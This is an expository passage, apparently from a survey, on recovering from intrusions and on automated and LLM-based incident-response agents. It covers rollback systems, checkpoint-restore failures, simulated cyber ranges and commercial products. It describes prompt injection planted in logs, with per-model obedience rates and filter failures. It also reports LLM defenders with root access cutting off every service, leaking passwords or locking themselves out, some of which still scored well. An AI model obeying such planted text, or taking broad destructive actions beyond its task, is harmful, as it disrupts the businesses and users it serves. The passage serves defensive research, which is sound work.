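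Suppose the company copies the server's disk every midnight, the alarm comes early on Thursday, and the security log contains an odd sign-in at eight on Monday evening. The copies made since then may all contain the malware. The last copy from before the sign-in was made at the start of Monday, so restoring it erases just over three days of invoice records. Even that copy is infected if the attacker first broke in the week before and deleted the log entries.

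A saved copy that doesn't contain the known malicious file may still be infected, because the attacker may have left something else behind. The company should look for the earliest sign of the intruder in every available record, including those from the firewall and other machines, and choose a copy made before that date and time.

Rollback can also treat programs and data separately. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes the usual procedure: reinstall the operating system and applications, patch the known flaws, and then retrieve the uncorrupted data. This avoids trusting the old programs, but someone has to work out which data the attacker changed.

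A backup made before the attack still contains the weakness that let the attacker in. It has the old passwords, the unpatched flaw and no rule blocking the attacker's address, so the attacker could return within minutes. A company should restore the backup on an isolated network, then patch the flaw and change the passwords before reconnecting the server. The restore would undo any password changes made earlier.

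Restoring the machine cannot make stolen information secret again, and the company may owe its customers more than a warning. Course notes from the University of Washington give free credit monitoring after a data breach as an example of compensation.

### Tracing the attacker's changes

The response agent could reverse its own changes and leave everything else alone. But the attacker's changes are not in the agent's journal, just as the virus was missing from the journal in Burgess and Couch's firewall example. Goel and colleagues therefore recorded what every program did. Their Linux system, Taser, works in four steps:

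1. A module in the kernel logs operations on files, programs and network connections.
2. After an attack, an administrator or a detection tool points to something suspicious, such as an altered file. Taser follows the log backward to the program that wrote the file, the program that started that one, and finally a network connection. The administrator confirms the source.
3. Taser follows the log forward from the source and marks everything it affected as tainted.
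4. For each tainted file, Taser takes the version in an older snapshot and repeats the legitimate changes made before the first tainted one. It leaves untainted files as they are.

It is hard to decide whether a program that reads a tainted file should also count as tainted. If it does, and the attacker adds an account to the password file, Taser would undo the work of every user who signs in afterwards, because each sign-in reads that file. If Taser ignores reads, it may miss programs that the attacker influenced. Goel and colleagues offer several policies, from cautious to permissive, and let the administrator list shared files that do not spread taint.

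Taser was tested for about a week on a server running a photo album website, with simulated users. Five of the six scenarios involved an intruder, and the other involved a botched software installation. The table shows recovery a week after each incident. In the last two columns, the first number is how many legitimate changes Taser wrongly undid, and the second is how many unwanted changes it missed.

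| Scenario | Changes to undo | Legitimate changes lost by restoring a snapshot | Cautious policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal file storage | 507 | 4,154 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Deleted source code | 739 | 5,338 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered grades | 167 | 4,617 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered database | 3 | 2,557 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Botched installation | 350 | 5,006 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
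| Guessed password | 39 | 4,982 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The snapshot column is based on a copy made just before the attack. A real company's latest copy would be older, so it would lose more. Goel and colleagues ran both kinds of policy and inspected only the few changes on which the results differed. But in two scenarios they had to extend the list of shared files because the first run marked too much as tainted.

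The small error counts also don't show how serious the loss was in the database scenario. The cautious policy restored the database to its state before the attacker's deletions, but Taser could not recover the legitimate entries that customers' programs added afterwards. On the invoice server, the lost entries would be the records the company most wants to keep.

One day after the attack, recovery took about five minutes; after a week, it took about an hour. The server produced 1.9 GB of logs a day. Logging slowed a web server by 7.4% under heavy load. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, a follow-up by the Taser team, reported that Taser worked well for attacks confined to one session, but that attacks often span several sessions that are hard to connect.

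### Repeating the legitimate work

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, which keeps legitimate work that an attacker has affected by repeating it rather than discarding it. In the paper's main example, an attacker alters a shared script that users run to produce PDF files. Retro restores the original script, runs the users' commands again, and keeps the new results.

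Before repeating an action, Retro checks whether its input changed. For example, an attacker might add an account to the password file before a user called Alice signs in. The sign-in program needs only Alice's line, which is the same with or without the attacker's account, so Retro leaves her session alone. In one real attack, this check cut the repair from 430 programs and 274 files to one program and four files.

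Retro cannot change what somebody has already seen. If the repaired commands would have displayed something different, it emails the user a comparison. If the commands would have sent different data over the network, it prompts the administrator to decide what to do.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten scenarios: two attacks recorded on a decoy machine, two they designed to be difficult, and the six from the Taser tests. In all ten, Retro undid all the attacker's changes and kept all the legitimate ones. Five of the repairs needed no human input according to their detailed results, but six according to their summary. In the database scenario, Retro reran the users' update script, which kept the later entries.

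The hardest case was an altered sign-in program. Every later session depended on it, and Retro could not repeat the users' side of a session, so the administrator had to redo each one by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system.

Retro's logging was expensive when it shared a single processor core with the server's other work:

| Workload | Without Retro | With Retro, one core | With Retro, two cores |
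|---|---|---|---|
| Build the Linux kernel | 295 s | 557 s | 351 s |
| Busy web server | 7,260 requests/s | 3,195 requests/s | 5,453 requests/s |
| Conference submission site | 20.4 requests/s | 15.1 requests/s | 20.0 requests/s |

The submission site produced 4 GB of logs a day, so a 2 TB disk could hold more than a year of logs. The extreme workloads produced 100 to 150 GB a day and would fill the same disk in two or three weeks. Once Retro has deleted the logs of the original break-in, it can no longer undo the attack from its source. The repair also begins with a restart, so it should wait until the attack is contained and the company can take the server offline.

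### Protecting the undo records

An attacker with administrator rights on the invoice server can delete disk snapshots, the agent's saved copies and its record of progress. The attacker can also alter a saved setting so that the agent installs something harmful when it undoes its changes. Locking the file does not prevent this, because an administrator can unlock it.

Taser's recording module sends its log over a dedicated network to a second machine, which stores it in files that programs can extend but not rewrite, so an attacker who later takes over the server cannot easily destroy records already sent. But someone who controls the kernel can stop the recording or send false entries from then on. Goel and colleagues assumed an intact kernel and hardened it against common ways of changing it. Two known attack tools failed against these defences. Retro makes a similar assumption and also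 requires that nobody has tampered with its logs or checkpoints.

The remote store needs separate credentials. If the response agent can delete old backups, an attacker who takes over the agent can delete them too. The agent should be able to add and read records, but the store should enforce how long they are kept. Products that undo ransomware damage also need saved copies that the attacker cannot reach.

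*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping approvals and the log in a store that the agent cannot modify. The software around the model, not the model, writes each log entry. Each entry contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous one, so if someone later alters or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match. This makes tampering visible but does not prevent it. Shah and Kathrotia note that an attacker can still flood the log or steer the agent into actions that nobody records.

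### Restoring an LLM agent

The agent itself may also need restoring after a crash. If it runs on an LLM, it may then word the same request differently. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that made a payment, crashed and returned to a checkpoint from before the payment. It repeated the payment in all ten trials, whereas ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The restored agent generated a new reference number, so the bank's duplicate check missed the repeat payment.

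Zheng and colleagues also restored an agent to a point when it still held a single-use approval. When the service checked only that the approval was genuine, the agent could use it again in both trials, but a service that kept a list of used approvals refused every repeat. Without that list, an agent allowed to enable the account on the invoice server once could enable it again after every restore. The list has to be stored where the agent can't roll it back.

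ACRFence, a defence its designers have proposed but not built, would log every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, it would return the recorded answer to a repeated request and block a materially different one until someone explicitly started a new branch. It would depend on a second LLM to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. For repeated requests, a stored idempotency key is simpler.

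Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, looked for such problems more widely. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored a random checkpoint in each run, and counted five kinds of failure. The examples apply them to the invoice server:

| Failure | Share of 1,735 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | 67.2% | The malicious file returns, but the agent still remembers a clean scan |
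| Its parts come from different moments | 28.2% | The agent's notes postdate the update, but the saved files predate it |
| The outside world has changed | 11.4% | The saved list of approvers includes someone who has left |
| The repeated work takes another path | 67.7% | A second scan samples different files and misses the malware |
| The agent forgets an outside effect | 2.3% | It creates a second password and loses track of the first |

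Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant if it could change the outcome of the task, so these percentages do not measure how often an attacker would succeed. The last figure is probably low because few of their tasks affected outside services. They did build attacks for a sample of 30 failures by supplying the agent with malicious instructions, and all 30 worked. A system that saved its whole isolated environment, including memory, avoided the first two kinds of failure but not the others.

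If an agent crashes between taking an external action and recording it in a checkpoint, recovery can go wrong whichever step comes first. Wu and colleagues caused this failure in 96 test workflows. When the action came first, 90 workflows went wrong, mostly because the restored agent could repeat it. When the record came first, 93 went wrong because the agent could skip an action it had never taken. Such a crash may be rare, but the agent can recover from it reliably only if the outside service helps.

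Part of an abandoned plan can also survive on the server that runs the model. To save time, the server may keep a key-value cache of intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested agents that had rejected a plan containing text from an attacker. The software deleted the plan from the conversation but kept the cache. The agent then had to choose a recipient for a sensitive file. In 25 of 63 cases it chose the attacker's recipient, although the new request did not contain the attacker's text.

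Of the seven models, two failed in all nine of their cases and three in none. Rebuilding the cache from the approved conversation prevented every failure. So did replacing the attacker's words in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, which shows that their meaning caused the change. Telling the model to distrust rejected material did not prevent all of the failures. The problem affects software that reuses a session's cache after a rollback. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request are not affected, and Zhang and Yang could not determine what happens inside commercial providers' hidden caches. A response agent should therefore start a new model session after any rollback.

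Even after a complete restore, the agent may repeat its mistake. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### Provoking the agent into harm

An attacker may not need to defeat the response agent if the agent can be tricked into doing the damage. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists action against a healthy machine as one of an attacker's goals. For example, false signs of infection on the invoice server might lead the agent to cut it off just before two o'clock. Such signs can fool a simple rule as well as an LLM. The paper describes this as a threat and does not report a real case.

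An LLM agent adds another risk because it reads logs that outsiders can partly write. For example, the log entry for a failed sign-in may include the name that somebody typed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an attacker with no credentials who uses such text to make a model label an attack as harmless or recommend no action. This can delay a response even if the model cannot run commands.

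*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a more direct danger, that an agent obeys commands planted in logs. Eight models investigated cloud problems with tools that appeared to run any command but only recorded it. With 32 planted texts and five trials of each, the share of trials in which a model issued the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. An instruction to investigate without fixing anything, which a response agent could not follow and still do its job, reduced the rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still obeyed in 30% of trials.

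A model that refuses the exact command can still issue another dangerous one. Sonnet issued one in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless logs, often enough to cause trouble without any attacker. Several of the models were already old when Shah tested them in April 2026, but the large differences between models are still a reason for a company to test the one it plans to use.

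Filters that look for malicious text performed poorly in Shah's tests. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's none, although both recognised the same texts when they weren't in a log. Koutidis and colleagues had better results with a filter that uses an LLM to check the input and output. It raised detection from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. However, most of their test material came from general collections of harmful requests, not from plausible repair instructions like Shah's. The median time per request also rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. A faster version took 0.18 seconds but detected only 58%.

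*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating what the cloud provider recorded from what a client supplied. Software would shorten the client's text, mark where it starts and ends, and tell the model to treat it as data. The paper's system did not yet include this defence. Marking may help, but a model can still misread marked text, so the agent also needs limits on what it can do.

Koutidis and colleagues let the model choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Ordinary software checks the details and writes the command, so a planted command cannot reach the machine as written. The software also limits how many actions the agent takes at once and how soon it can repeat one against the same target. But an order to disable the user "invoices" is valid whether or not that account is under attack, and limiting the number of actions does not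 help if one is enough to stop the business.

The check therefore has to cover the command's target as well as its form. A company can list its vital servers and require evidence from a separate sensor, or a person's approval, before the agent isolates one. Exempting these servers completely would give intruders a safe place to work, so the agent should still be free to take narrower steps on them, such as blocking a single outside address.

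## Experiments in simulated and emulated networks under attack

An agent learning by trial and error on a company's live network could cut off servers the company needs, so researchers train and test response agents on artificial networks. A simulator stores a description of each imaginary machine and updates it by fixed rules, so it can run thousands of attacks quickly. An emulated network, or cyber range, runs real operating systems on virtual machines. It is slower, but its firewall commands actually block traffic, and a wrong command can lock out the agent that issued it.

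### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Agents in simulators usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive numerical rewards or penalties, and gradually come to favour the actions that lead to better totals. The CAGE challenges are a series of public competitions built on a simulator called CybORG. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) describe them as the most used test of this kind. They know of no defender trained this way that chooses responses on a production network.

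In the second challenge, CAGE 2, an attacker and a defender take turns on a small company network. The defender can analyse a machine, remove malicious programs, restore the machine to a clean state or set up decoy services. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the penalties:

| Event | Penalty per turn |
|---|---|
| Attacker controls a user's machine | 0.1 |
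| Attacker controls a server | 1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 |

According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), a perfect score of zero means that the attacker never gained a foothold and the defender never restored anything.

The last row is the only penalty for disrupting service. Restoring a user's machine loses the agent as many points as leaving the attacker on it for ten turns, so if fewer than ten turns remain and the attack can't spread, the agent scores better by doing nothing. The penalty is also the same at any hour and for any machine. Restoring the invoice server would lose the agent one point whether or not it stopped the two o'clock run, and whether the clean copy was an hour or three days old.

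### What the simulators assume about execution

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a valid simulated restore may occasionally fail. But the action as a whole either works or fails, so the agent never encounters a half-restored machine and cannot learn to recognise one.

Software errors have also affected the results. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several of the defender's actions in CAGE 2 did not work as intended and that only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty. An agent trained in CAGE 2 may have adapted to these errors.

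The defender also sees more than it would on a real network. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) note that CybORG by default shows the defender everything the attacker does. They tried what they considered realistic chances of detection, such as 50% for a new user account and 5% for a new session, and found that these affected how well agents performed. They also noted that researchers had done little to check whether the simulated actions would work in real defence.

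In the CAGE 4 challenge, a team of agents defends the network, and their actions take time. Rice and colleagues found that if an agent receives an order while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the order without reporting an error. If the order was to restore a machine, the team still loses one point. The information the challenge officially gives an agent does not show whether the agent is busy, so it would have to keep track of how long its own actions take.

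The two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, avoid the problem because their developers wrote code that reads the simulator's hidden busy signal. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost a further 99.58 points per game and H-MARL a further 145.98. The actions that ran in H-MARL's games were identical at every step, so its loss more than doubled solely because of penalties for restores that never happened.

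Even with the check on, penalties for restoring machines made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss, and the challenge's published reward tables do not list them. Scores also vary by chance, with identical copies of a defender differing by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 games. Only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. A small lead in CAGE 4 is therefore weak evidence that one agent chooses better responses than another.

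### Adding isolation and patching

CAGE 2 has no action for cutting a machine off from the network or installing an update. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added isolate, un-isolate and patch actions. They removed the decoys, which they thought belonged in a permanent installation.

Isolating a machine changes one bit in a list from 0 to 1, after which attacks to or from that machine fail. The penalty for isolation is 0.2 for a user's machine, 0.4 for an ordinary company server and 0.5 for the operational server. Isolation does not remove the attacker's session, which becomes usable again as soon as the agent reconnects the machine. The agent can therefore learn to clean a machine before reconnecting it, as a real agent must.

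Patching is less realistic. Each machine has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that an attempt to exploit it fails. The score starts at 0, rises by 0.3 with each patch and falls by 0.35 with each attempted exploit, so one attempt cancels the protection from one patch. Tholl and colleagues wanted to represent an attacker who learns about the target, and to stop the defender from relying on patches alone. A real update closes a particular flaw and isn't weakened by attacks, but it may fail to install or break the invoicing program, and the simulation includes neither risk.

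The researchers compared two learning methods, DQN and PPO. DQN estimates the value of every action and picks the one with the highest value, while PPO adjusts the probability of each action in small steps. They tried 486 combinations of settings for DQN and 162 for PPO, running each combination five times for 150 games. The best average reward was −107.7 for DQN and −48.5 for PPO. After more tuning, PPO learned about equally well in the original simulator and the extended one.

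That result shows that an agent can still learn with the new actions available, but Tholl and colleagues did not report how often it isolated or patched anything, so it is unclear whether the agent used those actions sensibly. They acknowledge that taking turns is unrealistic and that much more work is needed before simulators can train agents for real use.

### From the simulator to real machines

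Agents trained in a simulator often do worse outside it. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites transfer experiments in which the success rate fell as low as 66% on emulated networks. Its own agent trains on an emulated network instead of in a simulator. The agent practises mostly in a model it has learned of that network, so it needs fewer slow actions on the network itself.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and then tested them on a cyber range of 37 virtual machines. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) explains that the simulator's designers hid the network's exact size, the attacker's strategy and the point of entry during training to prepare agents for surprises. On the range, an automated attacker worked for two hours while simulated users did office tasks. The agent could only power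 off a machine or block traffic between it and other parts of the network. Its score combined the attacker's gains with the service the agent interrupted.

One trained agent consistently beat a hand-written rule. The rule stopped the attacker but acted on every alert, so it interrupted service far more than necessary. Five people experienced in reading security logs outperformed both, mainly because they were better at dismissing false alarms.

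An agent also needs simulated users during training. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that without them an agent may learn to defend a network in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

### Language models with administrator credentials

The AI Security Institute's test had no active defenders, but Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents for both attack and defence in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by the company where several of the researchers work. The defender could write and run its own commands with root access, the Linux equivalent of administrator rights.

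On two Linux networks, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", secret files that prove control of a machine. The researchers tried three ways of placing the defenders:

| Defenders | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 | 0 |

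Each defender had instructions not to break the services on its machine, but nothing enforced this, and the score counted only flags. In the larger-network runs where the defenders lost no flags, they set every firewall to drop traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. An agent that did this to an invoice server would get a full score even though it had stopped the company from sending invoices.

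One defender guarding a single web server locked itself out by blocking all traffic before adding the exceptions it needed. The attacker couldn't reach that server either and captured 18 flags instead of 20, so the mistake improved the defender's score.

The researchers then used two more realistic ranges and gave the defender administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. Each result with a defender comes from a single run. On a company network of about 20 machines, an unopposed attacker needed just over four hours to take over 11 of the 13 machines it found. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took over six machines in 12 hours. The defender had changed every password in the company's central account system, but it had left the factory passwords on the monitoring software, which recorded the defender's commands. The attacker signed in there, read a new administrator password and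 took control of the system. A response agent needs a full log of its actions, but it should never put a password in a command that the log will record.

The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus. Four hours into the exercise, alias2-mini turned off password sign-in on its own machine without first installing the key that would replace it, and locked itself out. A timed commit would have restored the old settings. The attacker took over 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

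On a military network of about 15 machines, neither defender lost a machine. Opus detected the attacker in 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, although its firewall rules would have disappeared at the next restart. The alias2-mini defender installed its rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls. Strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out, so the result doesn't show that the agent's actions worked. The paper's summary puts attackers' success against defenders at 0–55%, which leaves out less favourable results, such as the four of six flags and the 11 of 13 machines.

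*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same two ranges, gave the defender more careful instructions. It had to back up configurations before changing them, check that nobody needed a service before stopping it, and test changes in small steps. The attacker still took between two and 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the company network. The ten military runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, although in one the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

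Some defenders caused harm despite the instructions. One caused five incidents by tightening settings too aggressively. Another ran a script that left a readable password in a temporary folder, where the attacker found it. A third locked itself out. Balassone and colleagues conclude that scripts an agent improvises can add more risk than they remove, and they recommend tested playbooks. They also found that dividing the network into separate parts mattered more than which model defended it. Their score counted machines lost, but not how often the defenders interrupted a service.

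### An agent beside a commercial product

Many companies already run endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software on each machine that watches for attacks and can act against them. On these networks, a new agent has to work alongside the EDR. Prinos and Brush (2026) tested this in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* with Microsoft Defender XDR on eight machines. The attacks came from NodeZero, an automated tool made by their employer, Horizon3.ai.

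Before each attack, the agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small security model from Cisco, chose protective settings from a fixed list. They could set most of these to block, only log, or stay off, but they did not stop programs or isolate machines. Ordinary code rejected settings that were not on the list, changes that exceeded a cost limit, and changes that it predicted would help the attacker. STRATUS has a similar rule against making things worse, but it measures the result after the change.

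The penalties, which stood for staff effort, were 0.33 for turning on a block without a trial period and 0.02 for switching it off in an emergency. Microsoft recommends logging for 30 days first to find out which legitimate programs a rule would stop. The agents often skipped this step, and the test could not show the consequences because nobody was using the machines for work.

Prinos and Brush ran 20 attacks over nine days and found that Defender's records, which Microsoft designed for security analysts, were a poor measure of the agents' work. For some rules, Defender reports a program at most once an hour, however often it blocks that program. One rule against password theft fired 55 times during the tests, mostly on ordinary Windows activity. The number of reported blocks could therefore include many false alarms or leave out repeated successes.

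Defender's automatic response also did most of the blocking. The rules the agents chose accounted for 1.8% of recorded blocks with Claude and 0.7% with the Cisco model, so the total number of blocks would overstate the agents' contribution.

The product's behaviour also changed during the test. Defender's automatic blocks rose from 111 in one attack to 991 in another two days later, although no agent had chosen protective settings for either. In early trials, old alerts had raised the machines' risk ratings until Defender cut off accounts and machines, which stopped the next attacks almost at once. The researchers later cleared the alerts and reset the ratings between runs. The results cannot show which model is the better defender, because there were only four pairs of trials and the product kept changing.

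During the clean-up, software could release the machines that Defender had isolated, but a person had to release each restricted user account in Microsoft's web portal. If Defender restricted the "invoices" account by mistake, a response agent could not undo the restriction through Microsoft's programming interface, whatever rights it had on the server.

### Testing execution as well as choice

These experiments are most useful for comparing choices, such as whether to isolate a machine or leave it running after a doubtful alert. They are much weaker evidence that an agent can carry out its choice safely. The simulators leave out half-finished actions, and the LLM studies found broken services and lockouts only incidentally, in tests that scored something else.

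A cyber range could test execution directly. Testers could fill the disk on a copy of the invoice server during the update, delay the firewall's reply, or restart the server after the third step. Some runs should start from a false alarm. The score would depend on whether the invoices went out, whether the agent's report matched the real state of the server, and whether an administrator could reverse the changes from the saved records alone. Each run would also need a matching run without the fault, as in UndoBench, to distinguish poor recovery from a poor plan.

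## What deployed security products do automatically

Many companies already let security software act on live machines without human approval. Most of these products select from a short list of actions that the vendor has built in, such as isolating a machine, disabling an account, ending a program or quarantining a suspicious file, rather than planning a repair as an LLM agent does. Microsoft Defender, a family of security products mainly for Windows, responds automatically in two ways. Attack disruption tries to stop an attack in progress, while automated investigation cleans up individual machines.

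### Stopping an attack in progress

For attack disruption, Defender combines alerts from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. It works out which machines and accounts the attacker is using, then acts against them. According to Microsoft, Defender makes these decisions with graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models. The company first runs each new detector in audit mode, where it cannot trigger a response, and then releases it gradually.

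Defender has four main actions for this purpose:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Other machines running Defender refuse traffic to and from the suspect machine |
| Isolate device | The suspect machine blocks most of its own traffic but can still reach security services |
| Disable user | The company's account directory suspends the account |
| Contain user | Machines running Defender block the account, which stays enabled in the directory |

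trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, an unsigned blog post from May 2026, explains that containing a machine depends on the neighbouring machines. Containing the invoice server would protect them from it, but customer files could still go to the attacker's address on the internet. Isolating the server would stop that traffic, but Microsoft supports automatic isolation only on workstations, the computers that employees use. "Disable user" works on accounts in a central directory, and the "invoices" account exists only on the server. "Contain user" mainly blocks incoming connections, whereas the stolen files are going out. Attack disruption would therefore probably not stop this theft, although Defender's antivirus might still catch the malicious program.

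Disabling an account requires powerful rights. For accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for company networks, Defender's software runs on a domain controller, a server that checks sign-ins for the whole network. By default it acts as LocalSystem, a built-in account with almost unlimited rights on that machine, but a company can choose a different account. If the user also has a linked cloud account, Defender disables that too, and either change can fail without the other.

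Microsoft also warns customers that their own automation may re-enable an account that Defender disabled during an attack, for example if a scheduled job checks that every current employee has an enabled account. The response agent and a configuration tool would conflict in the same way if they had opposite policies for the "invoices" account.

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt users, groups of machines and network addresses. Excluding a group of machines also affects automated investigation for that group. To turn attack disruption off entirely, the customer has to open a support case and explain why. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, exclusions do not apply to responses triggered by custom detections, so one of these responses could still disable an excluded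 account.

For domain controllers and similar servers, Defender can limit its block to particular ports and directions of traffic, which keeps essential functions running. This is closer to what the invoice server needs than complete isolation.

### Cleaning up individual machines

An alert on one machine starts an automated investigation, in which Defender looks for malicious files and settings. It then proposes or carries out repairs, depending on the level of automation the company has chosen. At the highest level, it carries out all repairs without approval. Three intermediate levels require approval only for repairs in core system folders, only for repairs outside temporary and download folders, or for all repairs. At the lowest level, Defender does nothing automatically.

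Attack disruption still contains machines without approval at the intermediate approval levels, although an administrator who chose "require approval for all folders" might reasonably expect to approve such actions first.

SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft made full automation the default in 2021, citing more accurate malware detection, better infrastructure for investigations and the option to undo any repair. Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* lists undo options for isolating a machine, restricting which programs can run, quarantining a file, removing a registry key, stopping a service and disabling a driver.

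These options restore settings and files, but not always completely. Restarting a service does not recover work it lost when it stopped. Microsoft cautions that some files quarantined as network threats may be unrecoverable, for example because the sign-in that gave access to them has expired. An undo can also restore too much. One command restores every file quarantined on the machine under the company's own blocking rules in the previous 30 days, so an administrator who wants one harmless file back could also restore a dangerous one.

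### Whether an undo reaches the machine

An administrator can release an isolated machine or re-enable an account from Defender's web console, but the machine has to receive the release command. trackr.live quotes a Microsoft warning that machines which send all their traffic through a virtual private network (an encrypted connection to the company) cannot reach Defender's cloud service once isolated. Microsoft supplies a script to force the release of an unresponsive machine, but only for certain patched versions of Windows.

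A machine that is switched off cannot receive an isolation order. Red Canary's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Isolation Requests Fail* confirms that Defender retries for three days and then stops, while some competing products keep trying until the machine returns. With Defender's limit, an infected laptop that comes back on the fourth day connects normally, but an order that never expires may isolate a laptop that someone has already cleaned.

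The console's history of past actions therefore can't show by itself which machines are isolated now. Microsoft has added a preview column that gives the current status of each measure as "active", "inactive", "not applicable" or "no status". "No status" means that Defender could not determine the status, perhaps because the action is still running. OpenC2 has no such "unknown" answer. However, Microsoft instructs administrators to select only completed activities when viewing the column, which hides partial and unfinished ones. After a failure, an administrator should remove that filter first.

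In the detailed logs, a table of events on each machine records the traffic and sign-ins that containment blocked, but not the containment order, so it may hold no trace of the containment if nobody tries to contact the machine. Another table lists attack disruption actions across the whole company.

### Putting encrypted files back

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Some security products keep earlier versions of the files so that they can restore them after an attack. Datto, which sells an EDR product, describes how this works in its guide *Working with Ransomware Rollback*, last revised in October 2026.

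Datto's software records changes automatically, but a person starts the rollback. A driver in the Windows kernel sits between programs and the disk and saves the old data as programs change files. When a program deletes a file, the driver first creates a second link to it in a protected folder, so the contents survive. The driver keeps recording even if nothing detects the attack.

The software tries to keep seven days of changes within 5% of the disk's space, a limit the customer can adjust. Heavy disk activity shortens this period. Ransomware can shorten it too, because encrypting many files produces many changes, so the company may have less history to restore from after an attack.

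The person who starts the rollback can restore files to their original locations or to another folder. They can undo either the changes made by a particular program or all changes since a chosen time. Undoing only one program's changes is safer for a company that kept working during the attack, because undoing all changes would also reverse legitimate edits.

Several kinds of data are not covered:

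- Windows itself, installed programs and the folders where programs keep their own data.
- Virtual disks and USB-attached drives.
- Live files of large database systems, such as Microsoft SQL Server and PostgreSQL.

The database exception exists because a database's data files and its log have to match, but Datto restores each file separately. If it returned them to slightly different moments, the database might not start. Datto does protect database backup files, and it can roll back simpler databases stored in ordinary files, such as SQLite. If the invoices are in SQL Server, the company needs database backups as well. Datto also advises against running the rollback software on database servers and other machines with heavy disk use.

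A person needs an administrator account on the affected machine to use the rollback program there. An authorised user can also start a rollback remotely from the web console, and the system adds that person's name and the time to the alert. Customers can exclude folders. Updates that replace the kernel driver wait for a restart. Datto announces these updates at least a month ahead, which gives administrators time to prepare for the kind of failure that CrowdStrike's update caused in 2024.

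Not even an administrator can directly open or change the folder where Datto's rollback software keeps saved versions. But a particular registry value makes the software uninstall itself and prevents it from returning. Datto's tamper protection blocks this value only if the customer has also installed the company's antivirus product. Otherwise, an administrator, or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, can create the value even with tamper protection on.

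Restoring the files does not remove the attacker. If traces of ransomware may remain, Datto recommends copying the recovered files elsewhere, reinstalling the whole machine and then putting the files back.

### Speed, false alarms and harm

Microsoft reports a confidence level of at least 99% for its containment actions, based on production data. The figure measures the precision of the detectors, so about ten or fewer of every 1,000 containments should come from false alarms. But Microsoft classifies the cases itself, and alongside the figure it does not publish the number of containments, how long the mistaken ones lasted or what work they interrupted. trackr.live also found no published false-alarm rate for the product as a whole.

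Microsoft's best-documented example of speed comes from a real attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after detecting malicious activity. It took 102 seconds to choose isolation, 14 to start the procedure and 12 to complete it. A faster isolation command would hardly have helped, because most of the time went on the decision. When Defender detected the activity, the user had already opened the malicious file and the second stage of the attack was running. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity after the isolation. Defender would have lifted the isolation automatically after a time if nobody had released the computer first.

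Quick containment does not always end an attack. In another case that Microsoft (2026) published in March, Defender acted against five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of sign-in attempts, but the attacker had already created other accounts on several machines, and the attack continued.

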